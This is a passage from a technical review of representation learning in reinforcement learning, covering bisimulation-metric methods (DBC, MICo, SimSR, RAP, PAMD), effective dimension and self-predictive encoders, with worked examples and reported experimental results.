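Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not pathological, because almost any set of random features produces such an example. Van Roy and Dong's analysis makes this less worrying for a trained encoder, which has adapted to the rewards in its training data. But where rewards are rare, that data may include none, and the encoder's features then contain as little information about the reward as random features.

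### Effective dimension

The number of features is a poor guide to how much data an agent needs. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a better measure. It considers a fixed policy and a fixed representation with $k$ features per state. The agent observes returns from $n$ states, sampled uniformly from all $S$ states, and fits the feature weights by least squares.

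Suppose we take a function that is 1 at state $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and look for the closest function that the features can express. If the features can reproduce the spike exactly, the value of state $i$ is free to differ from all other values, and samples from other states reveal nothing about it. If only a faint trace of the spike survives, the state shares its value with many others. The effective dimension measures the worst case over all states:

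$$d_{\text{eff}} = S \,\max_i \|P e_i\|^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the spike at state $i$ and $P$ finds the closest function. The result is never less than the number of (independent) features and never more than the number of states. A single feature can reach either end. If it is 1 in every state, the effective dimension is 1, since every sample helps with every state. If it is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, the effective dimension is $S$.

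For an encoder that sorts states into groups and gives each group its own feature, the formula reduces to $S$ divided by the size of the smallest group. The table applies this to the junction task with ten lamps and to the tree with 20 levels. Le Lan and colleagues' bound holds with 95% probability once there are at least $8\,d_{\text{eff}}\ln(6k/0.05)$ samples, the number given in the last column.

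| Encoder | Features | Effective dimension | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction task, place only | 4 | 4 | 198 |
| Junction task, every situation separate | 4,096 | 4,096 | 429,000 |
| Tree, bisimilar states merged | 21 | 1,048,575 | 66 million |

Dropping the lamps in the junction task helps a great deal because each place then collects samples from 1,024 situations. In the tree, the smallest groups contain one state each, and the agent learns the value of such a state only by sampling it. The encoder has few features but generalises no better than a list of all states. These numbers apply when the agent samples states evenly, which a real agent doesn't do.

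The bound splits the error in the predicted values into approximation error and estimation error. The approximation error is the smallest error possible with these features. The estimation error comes from having only $n$ samples and shrinks as $n$ grows relative to the effective dimension and the number of features. Adding features lowers the approximation error but raises the effective dimension, which often grows faster than the number of features.

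Le Lan and colleagues compared several kinds of features in a gridworld with four rooms. Features from the bisimulation metric approximated the value function better than features from the successor representation, which records how often the agent will visit each state and ignores rewards. The features from the successor representation still generalised well. Among features with the same approximation error, those with lower effective dimension had smaller total error. Features that represent values more accurately therefore do not necessarily make them easier to learn.

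They also measured the effective dimension of the last hidden layer in five deep agents on 60 Atari games, using 32,768 recorded states per estimate. The lower an agent's effective dimension, the higher it scored. Five agents are few for such a comparison, and they differ in much besides their representations, so the researchers also added a penalty to one agent's training to reduce the effective dimension. This raised the agent's returns when it learned from a fixed 5% sample of recorded play on 17 games. But the penalty also kept the features from collapsing into fewer independent ones, which would improve approximation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on generalisation.

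### Values change as the policy improves

In the Atari agents, the effective dimension began to rise after about a quarter of training. Le Lan and colleagues suggest that the representation had become too specialised to the current value function, which changes as the agent improves its policy.

For example, suppose a fork leads to hall C or hall D. Every action in C leads to a room with a button that gives a reward of 1, and every action in D leads to a room with a button that gives nothing. The agent's current policy never presses buttons, so every action in both halls has value 0. An encoder that fits these values perfectly may give C and D the same code. Once the agent learns to press the rewarding button, C is worth 0.9 (with a discount factor of 0.9) and D is still worth 0. The shared code gives both halls the same value, so the agent at the fork can't tell which way to go.

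*The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that a representation should be able to express every value function in the sequence from the first policy's to the optimal one, which it calls the value-improvement path. If the features approximate each of these functions to within $\epsilon$ on average, the final error in $Q$ is at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 19,800 times $\epsilon$. Representing the value functions of all possible policies would also work, but there are far more of those than any one agent passes through.

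An agent's future value functions aren't available during training, so Dabney and colleagues also train it to keep predicting the values of its past policies. This relies on past values resembling future ones. To test whether they do, the researchers trained agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames and saved each network every 2 million frames. They measured how well a weighted sum of the features from one point in training could reproduce the value functions of the 15 saved networks before and after it.

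Agents that also predicted past values had features that fitted future value functions better, and their mean and median scores were about twice the baseline's. Across the methods, the error on future value functions predicted the final score well, but not perfectly. There were three runs per setting.

One alternative had the agent predict values for invented rewards unrelated to the game's score. It did worse than the other additional tasks on average, but it did best on some games where the agent rarely finds a reward. That fits the tree example. Until the agent finds the leaf, all its past value functions are 0, so predicting them teaches the encoder nothing, while an invented reward still gives it something to distinguish states by.

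### Unseen starting points

So far the agent has been learning about the states in which it will later be tested. For test episodes that start elsewhere, Mustakim and Lehnert derived their U-shaped relation between loss and the number of groups from a more general bound. Their agent maps its history of observations and actions to one of finitely many abstract states, then follows the policy that is best for the merged training task. The bound limits the return that this policy $\pi^\phi$ loses in the test task, compared with the best policy $\pi^*$:

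$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^\phi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{\mu}\Big(\underbrace{e_r + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,e_p}_{\text{approximation}} \;+\; \underbrace{e_r' + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,e_p'}_{\text{estimation}}\Big).$$

$J$ is the expected return from the test starting points and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The errors $e_r$ and $e_p$ are the average differences in reward and transition that merging causes, and $e_r'$ and $e_p'$ are the average differences between the merged training task and the merged test task. The sum has two terms because one averages over the states that the best policy visits and the other over the states that the agent's policy visits. With all four errors at 0.01, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 2.2, compared with a $V_{\max}$ of 10.

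Using fewer abstract states raises the approximation error but can lower the estimation error, which gives the U shape. One source of estimation error remains however long the agent trains, because the situations grouped into an abstract state may differ between training and test, so that the same action has different consequences.

In Mustakim and Lehnert's endless "hot and cold" grid, an agent that tracked positions would have infinitely many states to learn about. Eight abstract states, one for each movement direction, are enough for nearly optimal play. These states are the same two steps from the goal and two thousand steps from it, so what the agent learns nearby still applies far away.

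In the experiment, the abstract state was the agent's memory of its last few steps. Remembering four steps worked better than remembering one or two, but longer memories did worse. Longer memories describe the agent's position more exactly, but with them, an agent that started 50 steps from the goal met sequences it had never seen in training and could only move at random. It made few mistakes on sequences it had seen. When it started farther from the goal, it made more mistakes in total, but no more per step of distance.

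In a second example, a sign at the start points left or right to the goal, and every place after it looks blank. An agent that remembers only the sign walks straight to the goal from any distance. An agent that uses its full history soon does no better than chance on longer walks, because it has never seen a history that long. But if all training starts are on one side of the goal, the agent sees only one of the two signs, and merging states can't help it learn what the other one means.

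Mustakim and Lehnert's theory describes what a suitable abstraction would achieve, and they leave the design of algorithms that learn one to later work. In the experiment they computed the policy by listing every case, so it doesn't show that a trained network would settle on four steps of memory or eight directions. Only the starting points differ between training and test, while rewards, transitions and the way observations arise stay the same. The abstraction also has to assign every possible history to an abstract state in advance, including those that never occur in training, and the agent under a green lamp lacks that assignment.

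## Training an encoder to match behavioural distances

An agent that sees images can train its encoder so that the distance between two encoded vectors matches the behavioural distance between the two observations. The agent doesn't know the behavioural distance in advance, so it must estimate that distance while training the encoder. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a practical algorithm, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which later methods modify.

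### One DBC update

DBC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. SAC trains a critic, which estimates $Q$, and a policy, which learns to choose actions with high estimates and gets a small bonus for staying random. DBC adds a dynamics model, a network that takes a vector and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next vector. The agent stores every observation, action, reward and next observation in a replay buffer. After each step in the environment it does the following:

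1. It draws a batch of recorded transitions and shuffles a copy of the batch, so that every transition $i$ has a random partner $j$.
2. It updates the critic, moving each estimate of $Q$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next observation, and then updates the policy. The critic's error also changes the encoder, so the vectors reflect differences in action value.
3. It encodes the two observations of each pair as $z_i$ and $z_j$ and updates the encoder to reduce the loss $J$ below.
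4. It updates the dynamics model, moving the predicted next vector towards the encoding of the recorded next observation. This step changes the encoder too.

The loss in step 3 is

$$J(\phi) = \big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - T_{ij}\big)^2, \qquad T_{ij} = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W_2(\hat P_i, \hat P_j).$$

The first term is the distance between the two vectors, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. $T_{ij}$ is the target, the gap between the recorded rewards plus the discounted distance between the predicted next vectors. $\hat P_i$ is the distribution that the dynamics model predicts from $z_i$ and the recorded action $a_i$. The update treats $T_{ij}$ as a constant, so training moves the distance towards the target without moving the target. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong describe this as an approximate version of the round-by-round computation of the metric, in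 which each round takes the previous round's distances as given.

$W_2$ is a relative of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. DBC uses it because it has a simple formula for two Gaussians. If the entries of a predicted vector vary independently, with means $m_k$ and standard deviations $s_k$ for transition $i$, and $m'_k$ and $s'_k$ for transition $j$, then

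$$W_2^2 = \sum_k \Big[ (m_k - m'_k)^2 + (s_k - s'_k)^2 \Big],$$

where $k$ runs over the entries of the vector. The agent therefore has no transport problem to solve.

In the junction task, suppose the encoder currently gives A the vector $(0.2, 0.1)$ and B the vector $(0.5, 0.2)$, so the distance between them is 0.4. Neither place gives a reward. The model predicts that A leads to a vector near $(1, 0)$ and B to one near $(0, 0)$, with the same spread, so $W_2 = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the update moves A and B apart. Suppose also that two images of A, one under a red lamp and one under a blue lamp, have vectors 0.3 apart. Both rewards are 0, and a model that has learned that A leads to L under either lamp predicts the same distribution for both images. The target is 0, so the update moves the two vectors closer together.

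Zhang and colleagues update the three components in turn because a single combined loss was less stable.

### Where the update departs from the theory

The proofs about the on-policy metric assume exact rewards, exact transitions and a fixed policy. DBC departs from these assumptions in five ways.

- **Replayed actions.** The metric compares expected rewards under the current policy. The loss compares the rewards of single recorded actions, many of which an earlier policy chose. If the buffer contains a left turn and a right turn at L, the loss sees rewards of 1 and 0 and moves two images of the same junction apart.
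- **A different Wasserstein distance.** The theory uses $W_1$, and $W_2$ is never smaller. The formula also requires Gaussian predictions, and a Gaussian describes a next state that is either L or R as a blur around the point between them.
- **Mismatched norms.** The loss measures the gap between $z_i$ and $z_j$ by absolute differences, but $W_2$ uses ordinary Euclidean distance. The gap between $(0,0)$ and $(3,4)$ is 7 by one measure and 5 by the other. For vectors with 50 entries the two can differ by a factor of 7.
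- **A learned model.** The target depends on predicted next vectors, which may be wrong.
- **A changing policy.** Every improvement in the policy changes the distances that the encoder should match.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that the second, third and fourth of these break the conditions under which a unique metric has been proved to exist. According to Luo and colleagues, the released code differs further by measuring both the reward gap and the gap between vectors with the Huber distance, which acts like a square for small differences and like an absolute value for large ones, and by also training the encoder to predict the reward.

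Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for a changing policy, but they assume that the policy keeps improving. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that the policy gets its information through the encoder, so a bad encoder can stop the policy from improving and make the assumption false. *Policy-Independent Behavioral Metric-Based Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that tying the metric to the policy can make the vectors less informative, so the agent may need more samples than it would without the metric.

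### Vectors that collapse or grow without limit

If every reward the agent has seen is 0, an encoder that gives all observations the same vector has zero loss, because the distance is 0, the reward gap is 0 and the predicted next vectors coincide. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding collapse. They prove that the largest on-policy distance is at most the largest difference in expected reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so without differences in reward the correct distance between any two states is 0. The original metric, which takes a maximum over actions, stays positive if some untried action would give a reward, but an agent can't estimate that from rewards it has never received.

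Rare rewards have a milder effect. If transitions are deterministic, the average distance $\mu$ between two states that the policy visits equals their average reward gap divided by $1-\gamma$. This follows from averaging both sides of the definition over random pairs of visited states. The next pair has the same distribution as the current one, so $\mu = \text{gap} + \gamma\mu$. If 1% of states give a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, the average gap is about 0.02. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the average distance is then about 2, while the largest possible distance is 100. On a pole-balancing task, the measured distances settled at the level this formula gives.

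A collapsed encoder also makes rewards harder to find. The policy receives the same vector in every state, so it can't choose actions based on the state, and the agent may never reach the reward that would separate the vectors.

The vectors can also grow without limit, which Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call embedding explosion. The true metric can't exceed the range of rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, but the loss doesn't impose this limit on the learned one. If the dynamics model always predicts next vectors that are 1.2 times as far apart as the current ones, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is at least $0.99 \times 1.2 = 1.188$ times the current distance. After ten rounds the distances have grown by a factor of 5.6, and they keep growing.

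Their remedy for explosion is a limit on vector length. Any vector that is too long, whether it comes from the encoder or from the dynamics model, is shortened to

$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

which is 50 for rewards between 0 and 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Two vectors of that length are at most 100 apart, the largest distance that the true metric allows. They prove that if the model's predictions stay within the set of real representations, the learned model has exactly one metric, and that metric respects the limit.

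The method uses two additions to prevent collapse. One is an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself when the dynamics model predicts the next vector badly. It creates differences in reward before the agent has found any real reward, and it should fade as the predictions improve. The other is inverse dynamics, which trains a network to predict the agent's action from the vectors before and after it. In the binary tree, for example, the network could not predict whether the agent had gone left or right if the encoder gave every state the same vector. A moving background doesn't help to predict the action, so this training doesn't push the encoder to represent it.

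Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested these remedies on pole balancing, with rewards only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC's vectors grew very large and it failed, while SAC without any metric solved the task. With the norm limit, DBC did as well as SAC. When they added random numbers to the observation, SAC failed too, but DBC with the norm limit and intrinsic reward still succeeded. On a second task, in which a weak car must climb a hill, no method made progress without intrinsic reward, and DBC still needed the norm limit to be stable. Adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and steadier.

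Both additions make the encoder keep information that may be irrelevant to the task's reward, such as how to reach a dead end. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also had to set the weights of the two additions by trial and error.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses collapse differently. The agent predicts a Gaussian distribution of rewards for each vector and action, and the loss compares random draws from these distributions instead of the recorded rewards. The standard deviation has a positive minimum, so the average gap between two draws is always positive. For example, independent draws from two distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 differ by 0.11 on average.

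This prevents a distance of 0, but the 0.11 is the same for every pair of states with such predictions, including two images of one state, so it contains no information about which states differ. Encoders trained on predicted rewards did better than those trained on actual rewards on most of the three robot-manipulation tasks in one comparison. But the predictor learns the sum of the next several rewards, which already gives a signal to states a few steps before a reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random draws.

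### What MICo, SimSR and RAP change

Three later methods also regress a distance between vectors onto a target, but change how they measure the distance and compare next states. The table follows Luo and colleagues' reading of the released code, which sometimes differs from the papers.

| Method | Reward gap | Comparison of next states | Distance between vectors | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
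| DBC | Huber | $W_2$ between Gaussian predictions | Huber | Layer normalisation |
| DBC with norm limit | Huber | $W_2$, with single-point predictions | Huber | Maximum length |
| MICo | Absolute | Recorded next states, paired at random | Based on angle | Layer normalisation |
| SimSR | Absolute | Sampled next vectors, paired at random | Cosine | Length 1 |
| RAP | Corrected for variance | $W_2$ between Gaussian predictions | Based on angle | Layer normalisation |

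For image inputs, these methods apply layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard mean and spread.

**MICo** needs no dynamics model, because it takes the recorded next observations as its samples. To allow for a state's positive distance from itself, Castro and colleagues use

$$U(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\phi(x)\|^2 + \|\phi(y)\|^2\big) + \beta\,\theta(x,y),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The distance from a state to itself is then its squared length. State A had a self-distance of 0.45 under the policy that turned by lamp colour, so its vector should have length 0.67. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target, which keeps training stable.

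In **SimSR**, Zang, Li and Wang (2022) consider positive self-distances a risk for collapse, so they scale every vector to length 1 and use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each state is then at distance 0 from itself. Without the scaling, their agent did not reach acceptable performance. They get the vectors for next states either from recorded observations or from a group of dynamics models, picking one model at random for each prediction.

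The paper states that SimSR has the same fixed point as MICo, but the cosine distance from a state to itself is always 0, so it can't equal MICo's self-distance where that is positive. For state A, the target would be 0.45. A self-distance of 0 also doesn't rule out collapse. If all rewards are 0, an encoder that maps every observation to the same unit vector fits the loss perfectly.

**RAP** is the work of Chen and Pan (2022), in *Learning Representations via a Robust Behavioral Metric for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish two sources of error in earlier methods: replacing the metric with one that is easier to compute, and approximating that replacement with distances between vectors. Liang and colleagues describe RAP as removing the variance of the reward. For independent rewards the average squared difference is

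$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1 - r_2)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[r_1] - \mathbb{E}[r_2]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2).$$

For the agent that tosses a coin at L and at R, the average squared difference is 0.5, which is the sum of the two variances of 0.25. Subtracting the variances gives 0, the correct on-policy reward gap.

*Approximated Behavioral Metric-based State Projection for Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related distance in a setting where several agents each train an encoder on their own data. This distance is the difference in expected rewards plus the distance between the expected next states. Comparing averages avoids the noise of random pairing, but it doesn't distinguish a state that always leads to the midpoint of two places from one that leads to each of them half the time.

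### Fixed datasets with missing transitions

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Earlier studies found that encoders trained on behavioural distances did worse in this setting than encoders trained in other ways, even though the policy that produced the data never changes, which should suit metric learning. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes this mainly to transitions missing from the dataset.

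The loss measures the mismatch between the learned distance and the target, called the residual, because the agent doesn't know the true distance. Zang and colleagues prove that the error in a distance is at most the average residual divided by $1-\gamma$, where the average is over all the pairs of states that the policy would go on to visit. A dataset may not contain all of these pairs.

Suppose a dataset contains one step from $s_1$ to $s_1'$ and one from $s_2$ to $s_2'$, both with reward 0, but no steps from $s_1'$ or $s_2'$. Suppose also that the true distance between $s_1$ and $s_2$ is 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an encoder that places $s_1$ and $s_2$ 0.9 apart and $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ 1 apart has a residual of exactly 0, because $0.9 = 0 + 0.9 \times 1$. Training on a step from each of $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ could have corrected the distance of 1, and an agent that can still act in the environment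 may eventually collect those steps.

To fix this, they replace the squared loss with an expectile loss. If $\epsilon$ is the target minus the current distance, the loss is $\tau\epsilon^2$ when $\epsilon$ is positive and $(1-\tau)\epsilon^2$ when it is negative. At $\tau = 0.5$ this is a squared loss, and the learned distance settles on the average target. A larger $\tau$ penalises distances that are too small more than distances that are too large. If the targets for a pair are 0 and 1 equally often, the learned distance settles at $\tau$, so $\tau = 0.7$ gives 0.7 instead of 0.5. In a deterministic task, as $\tau$ approaches 1, the distance approaches the largest value for any recorded pair of actions.

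Zang and colleagues argue that this avoids the problem implicitly because it relies only on recorded actions. But it doesn't remove their own counterexample, where each state has one recorded step and so only one target, and the residual is 0 for every $\tau$. The expectile loss can help only where the data contain several actions to choose from.

They also correct the scale of the rewards in SimSR. With weights 1 and $\gamma$, the true distance can reach 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, but a cosine distance never exceeds 2. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward gap by $1-\gamma$, so that no true distance exceeds 1. A smaller weight on the reward gap loosens the bound on value error, so they recommend the largest weight that keeps the true distance within the range of the distance used.

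On twelve datasets of simulated robots, the encoder was trained first and frozen, and a policy was then trained on its vectors. Without reward scaling, SimSR failed on almost every dataset. With scaling, it did about as well as the same policy method with no learned encoder, and the expectile loss improved it further. On eight image-based datasets with three runs each, the expectile loss raised MICo's total score from 2,715 to 3,253, and the expectile loss and reward scaling together raised SimSR's from 3,507 to 4,043. The best of the four other methods for training encoders scored 3,571. Reward scaling harmed MICo, whose distance has no upper limit.

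### Comparing state-action pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, start from an example much like the coin-tossing agent at L and R. Two states have the same average reward, so the on-policy distance between them is 0, even though different actions produce the reward. They define a distance $G$ between state-action pairs and obtain the distance $U$ between states by averaging over the policy's actions:

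$$G\big((s_1,a_1),(s_2,a_2)\big) = |R(s_1,a_1) - R(s_2,a_2)| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s_1',s_2')\big], \qquad U(s_1,s_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[G\big((s_1,a_1),(s_2,a_2)\big)\big].$$

For the coin-tossing agent, $U(L,R)$ is now 0.5 instead of 0. But $U(L,L)$ is also 0.5, because two independent coin tosses at L give different rewards half the time, so $U$ alone still doesn't distinguish L from R. $G$ does distinguish them, because it assigns distance 1 between turning left at L and turning left at R. It assigns distance 0 between turning left at L under a red lamp and under a blue lamp. Training on $G$ also removes DBC's problem with replayed actions at the current step, since each recorded reward belongs to the recorded action.

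In practice, a second network combines the state's vector with the action, and the loss compares that network's outputs. The loss has no term that makes distances between state vectors equal the average of $G$, although the target uses those distances for the next states.

Their other change is to learn the weights in the target, which is $(1-c)$ times the reward gap plus $c$ times the distance between next states. The agent learns $c$ by reducing the same loss. With MICo's distance, $c$ rose in all nine test tasks until it levelled off, whereas with SimSR's it rose in some and fell in others. The learned $c$ is whichever makes the targets easiest to match. It need not equal the discount factor $\gamma$, and a $c$ below $\gamma$ weakens the bound on differences in value.

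The researchers added the original and revised losses to DrQ-v2, an agent that learns from randomly shifted images, and trained each version three times on nine simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds. The table gives the average return over the nine tasks after a million steps.

| Agent | Original loss | Revised loss |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 with MICo | 298 | 527 |
| DrQ-v2 with SimSR | 311 | 513 |
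| DrQ-v2 alone | 401 | |

The original losses made the agent worse on seven of the nine tasks, so part of the gain comes from undoing harm the metric loss had caused. TACO, a method that trains the encoder on sequences of actions, averaged 560 in previously published results. In a smaller comparison on three tasks, removing either the state-action network or the learned weight lowered the return in most cases.

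### Learning the distance between vectors

All these methods choose the distance between vectors in advance. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, let the agent learn it as well. Their distance is

$$\delta(z,z') = \sqrt{(z-z')^\top G(z,z')\,(z-z')},$$

where $G(z,z')$ is now a matrix that a small network computes from the two vectors. It weights the directions in which they differ, and the weights can vary from pair to pair. The construction makes $G$ symmetric and positive definite, so the distance is the same in both directions and positive for different vectors. It also divides $G$ by the sum of its diagonal entries, so the distance can't exceed the Euclidean one (apart from a tiny constant) and the network can't fit the targets just by enlarging its weights.

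These restrictions matter because an unrestricted distance can match the behavioural targets without any change to the encoder, so a low metric loss is weak evidence of a good representation. Roh and colleagues froze an encoder and trained only the distance. An ordinary network that took both vectors and output a number soon brought the loss close to 0. PAMD's loss stayed well above 0 until the encoder was trained too. In a walking task, the agent with the unrestricted distance earned much lower returns than the one with PAMD.

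To replace the distance in DBC, Roh and colleagues used a version whose model predicts a single next vector, because the $W_2$ formula for Gaussians requires Euclidean distance. The returns below are averages over five runs.

| Task | DBC, single-point model | With PAMD |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 710 | 818 |
| Cheetah run | 350 | 524 |
| Finger spin | 630 | 860 |
| Hopper hop | 33 | 181 |

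MICo and SimSR also performed better when PAMD replaced their distances. Simpler versions that only rescaled each entry of the vectors did worse on the cheetah task, which suggests that weighting combinations of entries contributes to the gain. The matrix requires a lot of computation for long vectors. Roh and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not made a fully controlled comparison with the strongest recent methods.

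A learned distance also weakens the link between the metric and the policy's input. Suppose the vectors for L under a red and a blue lamp differ only by 1 in an entry that records the lamp, and the matrix gives that entry a weight of 0.01. Their Euclidean distance is 1, but the learned distance is only 0.1, close to the target of 0. The policy takes the vectors as input without the matrix, so the lamp's colour can still affect its decisions. In the one test with natural video behind the robot, DBC with PAMD still clearly outperformed DBC without it.

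## Training an encoder to predict rewards, its own next state and values

An encoder can also learn which states behave alike without computing distances between them. For each recorded step, the agent trains the encoder so that its vector for the current observation, together with the action, predicts what happened next. Methods differ mainly in what they predict. Some predict the reward and the next vector, some predict only the next vector, and the loosest require only that the predictions lead to the right values.

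### Predicting the reward and the next vector

DeepMDP, whose bounds on value error appeared earlier, trains its encoder and model together to reduce its two errors, one recorded step at a time. The first error is the difference between the predicted reward and the recorded one. The second is the difference between the predicted next vector and the vector that the encoder produces for the recorded next observation.

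If both errors are 0 everywhere, two states with the same vector have the same expected reward and the same distribution of next vectors for every action. The same holds at every later step, so states with different values under a policy that sees only the vector must have different vectors.

In the junction task, the reward error trains the encoder to separate L from R, and the next-vector error then trains it to separate A from B. The encoder may still keep information about the lamp.

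Gelada and colleagues added the two errors to an ordinary agent on Atari games and reported large improvements over the same agent without them.

### How a stopped gradient prevents collapse

Without the reward error in its loss, an encoder trained by self-prediction can collapse, giving every observation the same vector, because the next vector is then perfectly predictable. DBC collapses in the same way when all rewards are 0.

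Many agents nevertheless train on self-prediction without collapsing, and the reason lies in how they update the encoder. Suppose an observation is a single number $x$, the next one is $x'$, both have an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.8. The encoder multiplies its input by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. The error is

$$(p\,w x - w x')^2.$$

The best $p$ is 0.8 for every $w$, and the average error is then $0.36\,w^2$. If training can change $w$ in both the prediction and the target, it can reduce this error by shrinking $w$ to 0, which is collapse. A stopped gradient treats the target $w x'$ as a constant, so training changes $w$ only through the prediction. The average slope with respect to $w$ is then $2pw(p - 0.8)$, which is 0 when $p = 0.8$, so training leaves $w$ unchanged.

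Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version for a list of states with several features each. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps. If the predictor is always the best one for the current encoder and the gradient stops at the target, the lengths of the features and the angles between them stay constant during training, so features that start out different can't become the same. In simulations on 100 randomly generated tasks, two features began to line up when the researchers removed either condition.

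A common variant computes the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, as MICo does. After each update, each weight in the copy becomes a weighted average of, for example, 99% its old value and 1% the current encoder's value. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to this variant, to predictions that depend on the action, and to encoders that read several past steps, but still only for linear networks.

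They also tested deep networks. On simulated robots, they measured how many independent directions the encoder's 50-entry vectors used. When gradients flowed through the target, this number fell far below 50 and returns dropped. The drops were smaller when the gradient was stopped or the target came from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. On 20 small grid-world tasks with rare rewards, only the slow copy preserved the number of directions. The number fell when the target came from the current encoder, even with a stopped gradient. The theory doesn't predict this difference between the two kinds of target.

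### What self-prediction keeps

An encoder that hasn't collapsed may still have learned nothing useful, since random features also differ from one another. Tang and colleagues therefore studied how training changes the features. Under a fixed policy, each eigenvector of the matrix of transition probabilities assigns a number to every state, such that the expected number one step later is the current number times a constant, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is near 1, the expected number one step later is close to the current one, and if it is 0, the expected number is 0 whatever the current state.

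They proved that training increases a measure of how much the features capture about transitions, assuming that the transition matrix is symmetric (a step from one state to another is as likely as the reverse), states are equally frequent and the features start at right angles to each other. With $k$ features, the measure is highest when the features span the same space as the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Training may not reach this maximum. In a two-state example with one feature, an encoder that starts near the eigenvector with the smaller absolute eigenvalue never reaches the other one.

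This analysis does not involve rewards. Suppose a scene contains a duck that changes sides with probability 0.05 per step, and a signal that shows which turn is rewarded and changes with probability 0.4. For a two-valued item the eigenvalue is 1 minus twice the probability of a change, so it is 0.9 for the duck and 0.2 for the signal. Every transition matrix also has the constant function as an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1. An encoder with room for two features therefore does best by keeping the constant and the duck and dropping the signal, which is the only part that affects reward. A lamp that takes a random colour at every step has eigenvalue 0, so it would be dropped even before the signal. Self-prediction alone therefore tends to filter out noise that is independent at each step but keep slowly changing distractors, whether or not they matter for the task.

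Learning values as well corrects this, at least in theory. Ni and colleagues prove that if an encoder predicts its own next vector and also supports the exact optimal values, it already contains the reward, because

$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big].$$

At A, $Q^*$ is 0.9 and the best value at the next place is 1, so the reward is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. Because exact values determine the reward in this way, a separate reward network is redundant, and an ordinary value-learning agent needs only one extra loss, for predicting its own next state. But learned values aren't exact early in training, and where rewards are rare they may be 0 everywhere for a long time.

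Ni and colleagues tested this by removing the reward model and three-step planning from an existing agent. After 500,000 steps, averaged over 12 runs, the simpler agent matched or beat the original on simulated robots, except on the humanoid, and it ran 50% faster. On the 20 grid-world tasks, adding self-prediction clearly helped, but predicting the next observation helped more. The grid-world observations were small and clean, which is when predicting everything is least demanding. None of their experiments used camera images.

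### Features in which value is nearly linear

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, an agent that learns a feature vector $z$ for each pair of state and action, so that the value $Q$ is nearly a weighted sum of the features, $z \cdot w$, where $w$ is the list of weights.

There are two ways to find $w$. The agent can learn values directly, by fitting $z \cdot w$ to the reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimate $z' \cdot w$ at the next step. Or it can fit a small model of the task, with weights $w_r$ that predict the reward from $z$ and a matrix $W_p$ that predicts $z'$ from $z$, and add up the rewards that the model predicts. Both give the same answer. A least-squares fit to a sum is the sum of the separate fits, so the direct method settles where

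$$w = w_r + \gamma W_p w, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w = w_r + \gamma W_p w_r + \gamma^2 W_p^2 w_r + \dots$$

The right-hand side is the model's sum of discounted rewards. Value error must then come from errors in the model, and Fujimoto and colleagues bound it by

$$|Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\big(e_r + \max_i |w_i|\; e_z\big),$$

where $e_r$ is the error in the predicted reward and $e_z$ is the sum of the errors in the entries of the predicted next vector. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 2 if the largest weight is 1 and 51 if it is 50. The largest weight plays the part that the smoothness constant $K$ plays in DeepMDP's bound.

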